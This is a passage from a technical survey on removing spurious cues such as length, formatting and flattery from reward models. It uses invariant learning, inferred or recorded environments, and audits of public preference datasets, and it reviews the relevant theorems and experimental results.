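Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that data without environment labels is not enough, in general, to identify which features are invariant, so a better search would not solve the problem. Their counterexample uses the same percentages as the length example, so it applies directly to preference pairs.

The first explanation is the length example itself, with two rounds of data collection as the environments. Annotators judge quality, and length predicts the label only for temporary reasons. In the second explanation, users actually want the longer, more detailed answer, which wins 85% of the time in both rounds. The feature called quality, perhaps a polished tone, is now the unstable one, agreeing with the label 80% of the time in one round and 70% in the other.

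Once the rounds are merged, both explanations predict the same data:

| Which response won | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Better and longer | 63.75% |
| Worse but longer | 21.25% |
| Better but shorter | 11.25% |
| Worse and shorter | 3.75% |

An algorithm that receives only the merged pairs must return the same model in both cases, and that model is wrong in at least one of them. IRM can distinguish the two cases if the round labels are restored, because a different cue varies in each. EIIL removes length in both. Lin and colleagues built a dataset of coloured digits that follows the second case, and on it EIIL kept the wrong feature and scored far below chance.

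Their Theorem 1 extends this beyond the example, since a joint distribution of two features and a label can be produced in more than one order. One process draws quality first, then the label given quality, then length given both. Another draws length first, then the label given length, then quality given both. With suitable noise, both processes produce the same distribution, even though the direct cause of the label is quality in the first and length in the second. More data of the same kind therefore cannot show which process produced it.

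Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023) reach the same conclusion for graphs, such as molecules, in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* To avoid it, they assume "variation consistency", meaning that the invariant part of the graph is either the stronger predictor in every environment or the weaker one in every environment. This does not seem to resolve the counterexample in *ZIN*, although they write that it does. Length is the stronger cue in every round under both explanations (90% and 80% against 75% in the first, 85% against 80% and 70% in the second). Both explanations therefore satisfy the assumption, yet they still produce the same merged data. Chen and colleagues' own method also groups examples by whether an assistant model predicts them correctly. The theorem behind it further assumes that the spurious part differs suitably between the two groups,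 which is close to assuming a good split.

EIIL assumes that the reference model's errors come mainly from the spurious attribute. This assumption is reasonable when a crude cue dominates the data, but we cannot confirm it from the merged pairs.

### Using records of where the pairs came from

*ZIN* replaces the missing environment labels with auxiliary information Z, meaning anything recorded alongside an example, such as the time or place of a photograph. A small network ρ turns Z into a soft assignment to K environments, and it trains together with the main model. The objective is

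minimise over (Φ, ω), maximise over (ρ, ω₁, …, ω_K):

R(ω, Φ) + λ · sum over k of [ R_k(ω, Φ) − R_k(ω_k, Φ) ]

Here Φ selects features, ω is the scoring rule that all environments share, ω_k is a rule fitted to environment k alone, and R_k is the loss on that environment's share of the data. The bracket measures how much the loss on environment k would fall if it had its own rule. If the shared rule is the best one in every environment, the penalty is zero. The maximisation finds the grouping, among those that Z allows, in which separate rules would reduce the loss most.

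Grouping by collection round gives a penalty (before multiplying by λ) of 0.010 for a model that uses only length and zero for a model that uses only quality.

Lin and colleagues prove that two conditions on Z are sufficient, and under further assumptions also necessary, for the method to find the invariant features. H(Y | X) denotes the lowest average loss any model could achieve when predicting the label Y from X.

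- **Condition 1:** H(Y | X_v, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | X_v) for every ρ, where X_v stands for the invariant features. Once the model knows the difference in quality, no grouping based on Z improves the prediction.
- **Condition 2:** for each spurious feature X_s there is some ρ for which H(Y | X_s) − H(Y | X_s, ρ(Z)) is at least a fixed positive amount. Some grouping based on Z must make the link between length and the label change.

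These conditions apply the two requirements from the previous section to every split that Z could produce. Condition 1 rules out any Z that allows the assignment to depend on the label. Lin and colleagues show that using a separate weight for each training example, as in EIIL, allows this, because the weights can encode each example's label.

In the joint objective, if Z identifies every pair individually, ρ can separate the pairs that the current model ranks correctly from those it ranks incorrectly. A separate rule for each group then predicts perfectly, so the penalty equals the model's entire loss. The objective becomes (1 + λ) times the ordinary loss, and the best model is the pooled one. EIIL avoids this only because it fixes the groups before training the new model.

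Auxiliary information of the right kind works well in the paper's simulations. In one, the spurious feature agreed with the label 99.9% of the time in the first half of a period and 70% in the second, while the invariant feature agreed 90% of the time throughout. Given only the time of each example, *ZIN* reached 85.4% accuracy on the hardest test environment, compared with 57.3% for pooled training and 85.5% for IRM given the true halves. On photographs of faces, where the task was to detect smiling and gender was the misleading cue, worst-case accuracy rose with the number of recorded attributes in Z. It was 47.6% with one attribute, which was no better than pooled training, and rose to 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven. IRM given the gender labels reached 75.0%.

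Lin and colleagues advise using as much auxiliary information as possible, provided that it is neither a direct cause nor a consequence of the label. In preference data, that favours records of how the responses came about:

- the chatbot version or sampling settings behind each response
- the date of generation, if annotators and instructions stayed the same
- the source from which the developer took the prompt, if people judge answers to all the sources by the same standard.

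An annotator's identity directly affects the label, so it generally fails Condition 1. Confidence ratings and the time an annotator took also fail, because they are consequences of the judgement. Written reasons for a choice are unsuitable for grouping for the same reason, but *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) adds them to the preference labels as evidence about the reward itself.

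An existing check on constructed environments needs adapting for preference pairs. *Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026) measures how much information the environment carries about the label, subtracts how much it carries about an ordinary model's prediction, and treats a result near zero as a good sign. When the responses are in random order, both quantities are zero for any split that does not depend on the order, so even a split into the model's correct rankings and its errors would pass. A stricter test checks whether adding an interaction with the environment improves a prediction of the label from the model's reward difference. For the split by errors, the interaction makes the prediction perfect. A small improvement is harder to interpret, because if the model still uses length, its reward difference should also predict the label differently across the environments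 of a good split.

### Using differences between annotators

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves that a developer can recover the non-spurious factors behind a text with or without a measurement of the spurious attribute. Recovery without that measurement depends on information that merged preference pairs do not contain, so it does not contradict the impossibility result.

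The easier case assumes a surrogate S, an observed variable that stands in for the bias, such as response length. Hidden factors generate each text, and the text determines the factors uniquely. Some factors, Z_S, depend on S, and the rest, Z_C, do not. The theorem requires that a change in S alters the probability of every event that involves Z_S, and two values of S can be enough to meet this condition. A model that reproduces the distribution of texts for each value of S then recovers Z_C up to an invertible transformation, meaning the same information in different coordinates.

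The argument is by contradiction. The recovered factors must have the same distribution for every value of S. If they still contained part of Z_S, the probability of some event defined by them would change with S. The surrogate therefore serves as an environment label, and the developer has to know which bias to measure. In a simulation with known factors, the recovered factors matched the true ones with an average R² of 0.83, where 1 would be a perfect match.

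The theorem defines the non-spurious factors as those independent of S, which is narrower than "what annotators ought to value". If S is length and complete answers tend to be longer, completeness is statistically dependent on S and belongs to Z_S. A reward model trained only on Z_C then ignores completeness, even though the theorem holds exactly.

Without a surrogate, Ng and colleagues use several human labellers. Labeller k gives the reward

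R_k = W_k · Z + noise,

where Z is the list of hidden factors and W_k contains that labeller's weights, many of them zero. In their illustration, one person's reward depends on factors 1 to 4 and another's on factors 3 to 5, so they share factors 3 and 4. The theorem says that the shared factors are recoverable. For these to be the non-spurious ones, every labeller must use all the non-spurious factors, and no spurious factor may influence everyone.

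Because of these assumptions, the impossibility theorem does not rule out the result. Knowing who gave each reward is extra information. Linear rewards and sparse weights restrict which explanations are possible, and the requirement about shared factors determines which one counts as correct. Labeller identity fails Condition 1 in *ZIN*, since people may weigh the same aspect of quality differently, but Ng and colleagues do not need that condition. They require people to agree on which factors matter, but allow the weights to differ.

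The proof requires demanding conditions. The labellers' weights must vary in as many independent directions as there are hidden factors, so a handful of labellers cannot separate dozens of factors. The proof also limits the number of factors each labeller uses, and the number they all share, to the true values, which a developer would not normally know. It treats the rewards as numerical, but a preference pair shows only which response scored higher. Ng and colleagues tested only the version with a surrogate.

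The assumption about shared factors could also lead the method to keep a bad factor or discard a good one. If every annotator enjoys flattery, the method keeps it as a shared factor. The method discards accuracy about doses if only the medical experts among the annotators can recognise a wrong dose, because that factor is not shared.

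## Experiments on tasks where the misleading cue is known

Researchers who plant a cue in their data, or measure one that is already there, can check whether a split exposed it. Most such experiments concern classification, and the best-known date from 2021 to 2023. They include the original tests of EIIL, which begin with coloured digits.

### Coloured digits

The task is to tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. A random 25% of the labels are wrong, so shape predicts the label 75% of the time. Colour agrees with the label for 80% of the images in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test set. Creager and colleagues merged the two training environments and applied EIIL to all 50,000 images, using the IRM penalty in the final step.

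The resulting classifier reached 68.4% on the test images, against 65.5% for IRM with the hand-made environments and 13.8% for pooled training. A classifier that saw only grey images reached 72.6%, and no rule based on shape can average more than 75%. Results varied by two to three points from run to run, which is about the size of EIIL's lead over the hand-made environments but far smaller than its lead over pooled training.

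Creager and colleagues then varied the share of wrong labels. Above 20%, EIIL matched or beat IRM with the hand-made environments. Between 10% and 20%, it did worse than IRM but better than pooled training. Below 10%, it failed because the reference model had learned shape, while pooled training did well. When they replaced the reference model with a hand-coded one that used only colour, EIIL did well at every noise level.

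Shape and colour predict the label equally well at 15% noise, so the theory predicts the reversal there. EIIL still helped somewhat below that point, perhaps because a network learns colour more easily than shape. Length is also easy to learn, which could give EIIL a similar margin on preference pairs, but that margin is probably too narrow. Colour agreed with the label 85% of the time in the merged digits, whereas length agrees in only 56% of pairs in HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback.

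High accuracy on a reversed test can also be misleading. One rival method in the same study, LfF, scored 90.0% on the test images and 15.0% on the training images. A classifier that uses only shape cannot exceed 75%, so LfF must have learned to predict the opposite of the label each colour usually had in training. Similarly, a reward model that penalises length would pass a test containing only pairs where the shorter response is better, so the test set also needs pairs where the longer response is better.

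### Birds, comments and labelled validation data

Waterbirds is a set of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a water bird on land, and 184 show a land bird on water. Researchers usually report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of bird and background that a classifier handles worst. Worst-group accuracy was 60.3% with pooled training, 78.7% with EIIL, and 84.6% with the true groups. EIIL's average accuracy was 96.9%, slightly below pooled training's 97.3%.

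CivilComments is a collection of comments from a news-commenting platform, and the task is to detect toxic ones. The groups depend on which identities a comment mentions, such as a religion or a race. Worst-group accuracy was 61.6% for pooled training, 67.0% for EIIL and 69.8% for training with known groups.

Creager and colleagues passed the inferred environments to GroupDRO, which minimises the loss in whichever environment currently has the highest loss. Neither experiment used the invariance penalty, so the results are evidence about the environments, but only weak evidence of how well IRM would have worked with them.

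The tuning also used group labels. For Waterbirds, Creager and colleagues took their settings from earlier work that had chosen them on validation images with a more even mix of groups. For CivilComments, they chose the settings, including those of the reference model, by worst-group accuracy on validation comments with group labels. They describe the result as an optimistic view of every method, since such labels are usually missing.

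The reference model selected this way predicted the same class for every comment, so it misclassified every comment in the other class. The inferred environments were therefore the toxic comments and the non-toxic ones, and the gain of 5.4 points came from GroupDRO giving more weight to the class with the higher loss. Preference pairs could not produce a similar gain, because splitting randomly ordered pairs by their label is the same as splitting them at random.

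Validation groups are easier to obtain for some preference biases than for bird images. A word count separates the pairs in which the longer response won from those in which the shorter one won, and a simple program can do the same for lists. Flattery is harder because someone has to rate the responses for it first. But a developer who has chosen length as the target no longer needs a method for discovering it.

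### Later tests of inferred groups

In *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2023) retested EIIL without labelled validation groups. They chose settings using a random 10% of the training data, as a developer who did not know the misleading cue would have to. They also proposed a new method, EDNIL, that depends less on its starting model.

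EDNIL trains one network with several output heads, each standing for an environment. Every example goes to the head that predicts its label best, and training makes the heads differ from one another. One loss term stops the heads from dividing the data by label alone. A second discourages groupings in which the average loss of the invariant model, which trains at the same time, differs between environments. This is meant to keep the split from relying on valid features once the invariant model has begun to learn them.

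The table gives accuracy in the hardest test condition. The last column shows results for IRM with environments that Huang and colleagues built from the known cue.

| Task | Pooled | EIIL | EDNIL | IRM, known cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, 20% label noise | 21.7% | 63.1% | 75.2% | 75.2% |
| Income, with race and sex as cues | 40.7% | 70.2% | 77.5% | 78.8% |
| Waterbirds | 72.8% | 68.6% | 78.6% | 83.2% |
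| Natural language inference | 52.6% | 51.7% | 54.5% | 56.9% |

EIIL still did well on the first two tasks, where the researchers had created very strong cues, but it fell below pooled training on the photographs and the language task. The Waterbirds figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because Huang and colleagues used a smaller network and added the more balanced validation images to the training set. They also found that ordinary validation accuracy is a poor guide to how long to train the reference model. It was slightly higher with a reference model trained for 500 steps than with one trained for 100 (95.8% against 94.7%), although the two gave very different results on the test groups and EIIL needs an undertrained reference model on this dataset.

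On the income task, removing the loss term that keeps environments independent of labels cut EDNIL's accuracy from 77.5% to 41.3%. That term would have no effect on preference pairs in random order, since any split that ignores the order already contains equal numbers of wins for A and B. Only the other term would protect quality, and removing it lowered accuracy on the income task to 72.5%.

In *ProME*, a more recent paper, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) report much higher worst-group accuracies of 93.1% on Waterbirds and 78.7% on CivilComments. Their method measures how much closer the network's representation of each example is to the average for its own class than to that of the other class, and splits the training data at the median. In one check, 68% of the examples in the lower half contradicted the misleading cue, compared with 1% in the upper half.

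ProME then refits the last layer of the network on validation data with group labels, and this step seems to matter more than the details of the split. Wang and colleagues found a worst-group accuracy of 78.9% with a split based on the network being trained and 69.0% with one based on a separate, frozen network, but both reached about 90% after the refit.

Zhou and colleagues tested how much the difference between environments matters. On artificial data, increasing the separation between environments from 0.1 to 0.6 on their measure raised the share of invariant features correctly identified from 20% to 100%. Their results on photographs are harder to interpret. On Waterbirds, IRM's worst-group accuracy rose from 74% in the low-diversity setting to 86% in the high-diversity one, but the accuracy of pooled training rose from 68% to 84%, so IRM's advantage shrank. The high-diversity data also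 had a weaker overall link between background and bird, which helps any method.

An experiment on coloured digits varied the gap between the two environments' colour rates. IRM scored seven points higher than pooled training when there was no gap and eight points higher when the gap was large. With no gap, the penalty has no difference between environments to act on, so most of IRM's lead must have another cause, possibly that the penalty also makes the network less confident in general.

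Zhou and colleagues suggest a check that doesn't require naming the misleading cue. It measures how much the correlation between each feature learned by an ordinary model and the label varies across environments, then takes the median over all features. On all three image datasets, this median was higher in the setting where IRM did better. In preference data, however, the median could miss a cue whose correlation varies. If the correlation varies for length but not for hundreds of other features, the median stays near zero. The regression on named attributes described earlier would still detect length.

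### Natural language inference

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. *IRM—when it works and when it doesn’t* (Dranker, He and Belinkov, 2021) uses this task to compare IRM with pooled training in three settings, each closer to real data than the last.

In the first experiment, the premise and the hypothesis were single letters, and the right answer was yes if they matched. The researchers added label noise and appended a second letter to the hypothesis that agreed with the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. At test time, the extra letter always matched the wrong answer. Pooled training got 0% right and IRM got 100%.

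The second setting used real sentences from SNLI, a standard dataset, and the language model BERT. A marker word at the start of the hypothesis signalled the right label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. When every marker was wrong, pooled training scored 79.2% and IRM 83.5%, while a model trained without markers scored 88.9%. IRM recovered a little less than half of the accuracy lost to the markers. The pooled model never depended on the markers entirely, because they were right 80% of the time overall and BERT could reach about 90% without them.

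The third setting used biases already present in two datasets, SNLI and MNLI. SNLI hypotheses that contain negation words are often labeled "contradiction", so a model can guess the label without reading the premise. In MNLI, sentence pairs that share many words tend to be labeled "entailment". Dranker and colleagues built environments for each bias.

1. They trained a biased model that could see only the misleading feature. For the first bias this was BERT with the hypothesis alone, which reached 70% accuracy. For the second it was a small network that received measures of word overlap, and it reached only 48%.
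2. They divided the data into four parts and scored each part with a biased model trained on the other three.
3. They set aside examples on which the biased model was close to guessing, and sorted most of the rest into those it got right (aligned) and those it got wrong (misaligned).
4. They sampled two environments in which 70% and 90% of the biased examples were aligned, and spread the others between the two.

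IRM brought small gains on misaligned examples. On SNLI, accuracy on these examples rose from 62.6% with pooled training to 65.1% with IRM, but it fell from 97.4% to 91.4% on aligned examples and from 84.5% to 82.6% on those without a clear bias. For word overlap, the score on misaligned examples rose from 62.7 to 64.1, but IRM's results varied by almost four points from run to run.

Some misaligned examples were hard to label. Each SNLI test example has five human labels, and in 31% of the misaligned examples only three of the five agreed, compared with 11% of the aligned ones. If 70% of the biased examples in one training environment and 90% in the other are aligned, about 17% and 13% of them would have disputed labels, compared with 31% in an environment made up entirely of misaligned examples. Sampling at 70% and 90% therefore reduces the contrast available to the penalty but keeps label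 quality more even across environments. The same compromise can be made with preference pairs.

Scoring each part of the data with a model trained on the other parts also carries over to reward modelling, where a large model can memorise its training pairs and leave hardly any errors from which to form a second environment. The biased model is harder to adapt. A hypothesis alone cannot determine whether the premise implies it, so anything a hypothesis-only model learns is misleading. The corresponding reward model would see the two responses without the prompt, but it could still recognise a clear explanation or a false statement, which are valid reasons to prefer one response over the other. A model that sees only word counts and formatting would be safer.

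Dranker and colleagues then varied three properties of the data, one at a time.

- **Bias strength** is how often the cue points to the right label among the examples that contain it. They kept a gap of 20 percentage points between the environments and raised both rates. Pooled training got worse on misaligned examples as the bias grew stronger, while most of the IRM runs held up better.
- **Bias prevalence** is the share of examples that contain the cue at all. With planted markers, IRM overtook pooled training only when the cue was present in most of the data.
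- **Dataset size** mattered most for the natural biases. IRM lost to pooled training on small samples, and for word overlap it won only at the largest size they tried in that comparison, about 150,000 examples.

Preference data meet the three conditions unevenly. Prevalence corresponds to the share of pairs whose responses differ in the attribute, which is close to 100% for length and lower for lists. Strength corresponds to the agreement rate, and the measured rates for length and lists are low compared with the 70% and 90% in these experiments' main environments. Many preference datasets also contain fewer than 150,000 pairs.

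Some IRM runs on the smaller natural datasets fell to near-chance accuracy because the penalty had removed the useful features along with the cue. Developers can spot these runs immediately from their low training accuracy and discard them without a special test set.

The improvement did not extend to outside tests. On HANS, a set of sentence pairs written to detect models that rely on word overlap, the model from pooled training labelled 0.41% of one group of non-entailed pairs correctly and the IRM model 0.18%, even though the environments had targeted word overlap. On a set with rewritten premises, the two methods were about equal, at 58.6% and 59.2%. A reward model could also improve on held-out pairs from its own dataset and still give high scores to padding found by an adversary or by a chatbot during reinforcement learning.

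### Toxicity filters and corrupted text

*An Invariant Learning Characterization of Controlled Text Generation* (Zheng, Shi and colleagues, 2023) studies a task closer to reward modelling. A classifier scores a language model's output for toxicity and filters out the most toxic text. The classifier learns from human comments but scores machine-written text, much as a reward model scores responses from a chatbot that has changed since the reward model's training data were collected.

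They suggest two ways of making environments. The first is to split by media platform, since poor grammar might correlate with toxicity on Reddit but not in the comments of the *New York Times*. They did not test this, because all their training data came from the single platform behind CivilComments. When they split the data using existing records, they used the date of a comment and the number of identities it mentioned.

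Their second proposal, EVIAN, first corrupts the text so that the real evidence of toxicity disappears and only misleading cues remain. A simple model learns to predict the label from the corrupted version, and comments with similar predictions go into the same environment. They tried two kinds of corruption. One scrambled the word order, and the other kept only metadata, namely the identities mentioned and a rating of sexual explicitness.

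The first two tests used planted cues. In one, a special token matched the label in 90% of examples in one environment and 99% in the other, and invariant training was more robust than pooled training when this correlation changed. In the other, GPT-3 added grammatical mistakes to the toxic comments in the training data and to the non-toxic comments in the test data. Zheng and colleagues split the training comments at the median number of mistakes. Accuracy rose from 6% with pooled training to 16% with the heaviest penalty, which was still far below chance.

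The weak result may have to do with the split. Grouping comments by their number of mistakes varies how common mistakes are, but does not directly vary how they relate to toxicity. Splitting preference pairs by response length has the same weakness, unless the agreement rate for length differs between short and long answers.

The main experiment trained BERT on about 22,000 comments and tested it on text from GPT-3 that human annotators had labelled. One test set came from prompts found on the web. The other, called personification, came from a template asking for an offensive or controversial remark by a member of some profession. Of the three penalties, V-REx penalises differences in average loss between environments, while MMD and CORAL penalise differences in the network's internal representations. The table gives the loss on the personification set, so lower is better. The researchers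 chose the penalty strength on a held-out training environment for the first three columns of results, and on labelled samples of the generated text for the last three.

| Split | V-REx | MMD | CORAL | V-REx, tuned on generated text | MMD, same | CORAL, same |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pooled) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Random | 0.99 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.07 | 1.05 |
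| Date | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.07 | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| Identity mentions | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 1.01 |
| EVIAN, scrambled words | 1.08 | 1.05 | 1.02 | 1.11 | 1.08 | 1.10 |
| EVIAN, metadata | 1.01 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Zheng and colleagues found that, without samples of the generated text, no split significantly improved on pooled training. The F1 score, which combines the share of toxic texts a classifier catches with the share of flagged texts that are actually toxic, was 0.16 for pooled training and between 0.16 and 0.19 for the other methods. The splits made even less difference on the web prompts. Pooled training had a loss of 0.64 and an F1 score of 0.54, while the other methods had losses between 0.63 and 0.67 and F1 scores between 0.52 and 0.57. Tuning on generated text widened the range of losses on these prompts only slightly, to 0.61–0.68.

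With such tuning, the metadata version of EVIAN cut the loss on the personification set from 1.02 to 0.69. Zheng and colleagues report this as a significant improvement, but a classifier that answered 50% for every text would have the same loss. The F1 score rose only from 0.14 to 0.18 and varied by 0.11 between runs, so the classifier may mostly have become less confident in its wrong answers. Using the plain count of identity mentions gave a higher loss, 0.88, but a better and steadier F1 score of 0.22. The experiment therefore gives no clear reason to prefer inferred groups to recorded ones. The date of a comment, the nearest equivalent of a collection batch, never helped.

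EVIAN would need a change to work on preference pairs. If a model trained on the corrupted text predicts whether response A or response B will win, splitting at the median prediction puts pairs where the cue favours A in one environment and pairs where it favours B in the other. If the responses are in random order, this split is random. A developer could instead split by the size of the predicted gap, separating pairs with a strong cue from pairs with a weak one. The agreement rate for length might well differ between the two groups, but the agreement rate for quality might too, if pairs with very unequal lengths are also easier to judge.

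## Dataset audits: splitting by source dataset

Public training mixes often combine many older datasets, so a developer who records each pair's source can use it as an environment label without extra annotation. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) examined a mix of 700,000 pairs used to train several strong open reward models. The mix contains chatbot conversations judged by crowdworkers, Reddit comments upvoted by users and pairs labelled by GPT-4. Whether splitting by source exposes a bias towards an attribute depends on how much the labellers' preference for that attribute differs between datasets.

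### Comparing what annotators reward

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) compared seven preference datasets without choosing in advance which attributes to look for. They discuss five of the datasets in detail.

| Dataset | Prompts | Responses | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | A language model, sampled at high temperature | The crowdworkers |
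| PRISM | Annotators starting conversations about values | 21 different language models | The same annotators |
| Community Alignment | Annotators with the same instruction as in PRISM | One language model, told to give four answers with diverse values | Annotators in five countries |
| LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) | Visitors to a public website | Usually two different language models | The visitors' votes |
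| Reddit | Posts | Other users' comments | Upvotes |

The method has four steps.

1. Convert each response to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one response's embedding from the other's.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This is a small network that rebuilds each difference from a short list of features. Here it had 32 features per dataset, of which about four were active in a typical pair.
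3. Show a language model five pairs in which a feature is strong, and ask it what distinguishes the responses. A second model applies the resulting description to 300 other pairs, and the feature stays in the analysis only if these judgements correlate with its values.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from the feature while controlling for length:

P(A preferred) = σ( α + β · z + γ · ℓ )

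Here z is the feature's value, positive when response A has more of it, and ℓ is the difference in word count.

The results are changes in win rate, which make an effect look larger than agreement rates do. The change is the chance that A wins when A has more of the feature, minus the chance that A wins when B has more. If the responses are in random order and the agreement rate is p, the change is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so a change of +20 points means an agreement rate of 60% for responses of equal length.

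Each dataset has its own autoencoder, so the features do not match across datasets. To compare datasets directly, Movva and colleagues chose a dozen general features and took 10,000 random response pairs from each dataset. They had a language model judge which response in each pair showed more of each feature, then ran the same regression on these judgements.

Two things limit how far the results apply to a real training mix. The researchers removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions. The 32 features also captured, on average, about two-thirds of a trained reward model's improvement over chance, but only 30% on HH-RLHF, so the analysis misses much of what those crowdworkers responded to.

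### Jokes, tone and criticism

Several preferences reverse from one dataset to another. Flippant jokes raise a response's chance of winning on Reddit and LMArena and lower it on HH-RLHF. LMArena voters strongly prefer an informal tone, while the largest effect in PRISM is a dislike of informality. Reddit users like responses that take a critical stance and stress negative consequences, but annotators in Community Alignment dislike them.

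Reddit and LMArena tend to fall on one side of these reversals, and HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment on the other. This may be because the first two rely on volunteers who vote for what they enjoy, while the other three rely on recruited annotators following instructions. A developer who wants to remove tone from the score should therefore pair a dataset from one side with a dataset from the other. HH-RLHF and PRISM would make a poor pair because they tend to fall on the same side, even though their prompts and chatbots differ.

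When a preference reverses between sources, averaging across them makes much of the correction before the penalty acts. If jokes won 60% of the time in one source and 40% in the other, the average would be 50%, and the best bonus for jokes would be zero even without the penalty.

### Direct answers and formatting

Direct, on-topic answers and structured formatting do well across the datasets. On Community Alignment, lists beat narrative prose about 74% of the time, a margin of 48 points. On LMArena, responses with more headings, lists and bold text win about 60% of the time, a margin of 19 points.

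The penalty can act on the gap between 74% and 60%, but part of that gap may come from the two features being defined differently. The average of the two rates still favours lists, and the best bonus before any penalty is about 0.7, so any reduction in the bonus would have to come from the penalty. Splitting by source helps much less with formatting than with jokes.

Relying on differences in strength is risky, as directness shows. A direct, practical answer gains 36 points on Community Alignment, where the alternative often digresses into ethics or social criticism. On HH-RLHF, giving advice instead of asking a clarifying question gains only 7 points. Most developers would count directness as part of quality, but the penalty would push the reward model to stop rewarding it because of the gap between 68% and 54%.

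Zhang and colleagues found small stylistic reversals between datasets. On LMArena, 18.5% of preferred responses contained exclamation marks, compared with 15.8% of the others. In UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 supplied the labels, 22.5% of preferred responses contained them, compared with 24.0% of the others. These figures are shares of all responses, not agreement rates, but the small differences suggest that the contrast between the datasets is weak.

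### Length

More figures exist for length than for any other attribute. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured three early datasets: WebGPT, in which people judged long answers to questions; StackExchange, in which technical answers were ranked by upvotes; and RLCD, in which the language model was prompted to make one response worse. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) gives a figure for the Human-155k pool. The table adds these to the rates from earlier sections.

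| Dataset | Longer response preferred | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| RLCD | 63.1% | Singhal and colleagues, 2023 |
| Human-155k | At most 59.7% | *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, 2026 |
| StackExchange | 59.6% | Singhal and colleagues, 2023 |
| Anthropic helpfulness data | 59% | Le and colleagues, 2026 |
| HH-RLHF, test pairs | 58% | *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, 2025 |
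| HelpSteer3 | 56% | Le and colleagues, 2026 |
| UltraFeedback | 56% | Le and colleagues, 2026 |
| WebGPT | 55.7% | Singhal and colleagues, 2023 |
| RAIL | 34% | Le and colleagues, 2026 |

The Human-155k figure is an upper limit because the shorter response won 40.3% of all pairs, and some of the rest were equally long.

Apart from RAIL, which concerns responsible behaviour, every rate lies between 55% and 64%. The widest gap among these datasets is about seven points, between WebGPT and RLCD. Suppose the better response wins 75% of the time in both, as in the worked example with length rates of 90% and 80%. With pooled scores, the derivatives in the two environments are about −0.008 and +0.008, compared with −0.058 and +0.058 in that example. The squared penalty is therefore more than 50 times smaller than in the worked example, which already needed λ = 1,000.

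A reward model can rely heavily on length even when its training dataset has a low agreement rate. Singhal and colleagues trained a model on each of their datasets and measured the correlation between its scores and length among eight responses to the same prompt. The correlation was highest for WebGPT, at 0.72, although WebGPT had the lowest agreement rate. It was 0.67 for RLCD and 0.55 for StackExchange. The longer response had usually won in the pairs that the models ranked most confidently, and had usually lost in the pairs that they confidently got wrong. The models had probably learned length from a minority of easy pairs, which an average over the whole dataset hides. An audit should therefore also compare agreement rates among pairs that are easy for a trained model.

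Filtering can change the rates more than switching datasets does. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* examined methods that keep the training examples with the largest estimated benefit. After one of them, TracIn, cut Human-155k to a tenth of its size, the shorter response won 80.6% of the remaining pairs, compared with 39.9% after random selection. A developer who filters each source therefore needs to repeat the audit afterwards. The filtered and unfiltered pairs, used as two environments, would differ widely in how often the shorter response wins, but because the filter uses the labels, it could also change the link between quality and preference.

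### Flattery

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade how far each response agreed with the user's claims, from a strong challenge to explicit validation. The final column gives the agreement rate, excluding ties.

| Dataset (October 2026) | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Agreement rate |
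|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| LMArena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Two other graders found the same direction in every dataset. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) had already reported it for HH-RLHF, where annotators of the helpfulness data tended to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, other things being equal.

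A split between HH-RLHF and LMArena would therefore barely penalize agreeing with the user. Replacing either dataset with Community Alignment would create a gap of about seven points.

These averages mix flattery with justified agreement, because a response that confirms a true statement also counts as agreeable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues broke the results down by type of claim. For each type, they took the share of pairs in which the preferred response was more agreeable and subtracted the share in which it was less agreeable. For valid factual claims, the difference was 14.5 percentage points in HH-RLHF and 14.2 in LMArena. For invalid claims about morality or relationships, it was 3.4 in HH-RLHF, 23.4 in LMArena and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

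This is close to what invariant learning needs, since the reward for justified agreement is stable between HH-RLHF and LMArena while the reward for unjustified agreement changes. But this pattern comes from one kind of claim, and the reward model would have to recognise which claims are invalid. For disputed moral claims the gap was much smaller, at 14.7 and 19.6 points. The margin also varied with the stakes of the conversation. Between low-stakes and high-stakes conversations, it rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points on LMArena and fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. Two datasets with the same average can therefore differ considerably in the conversations where flattery does most harm.

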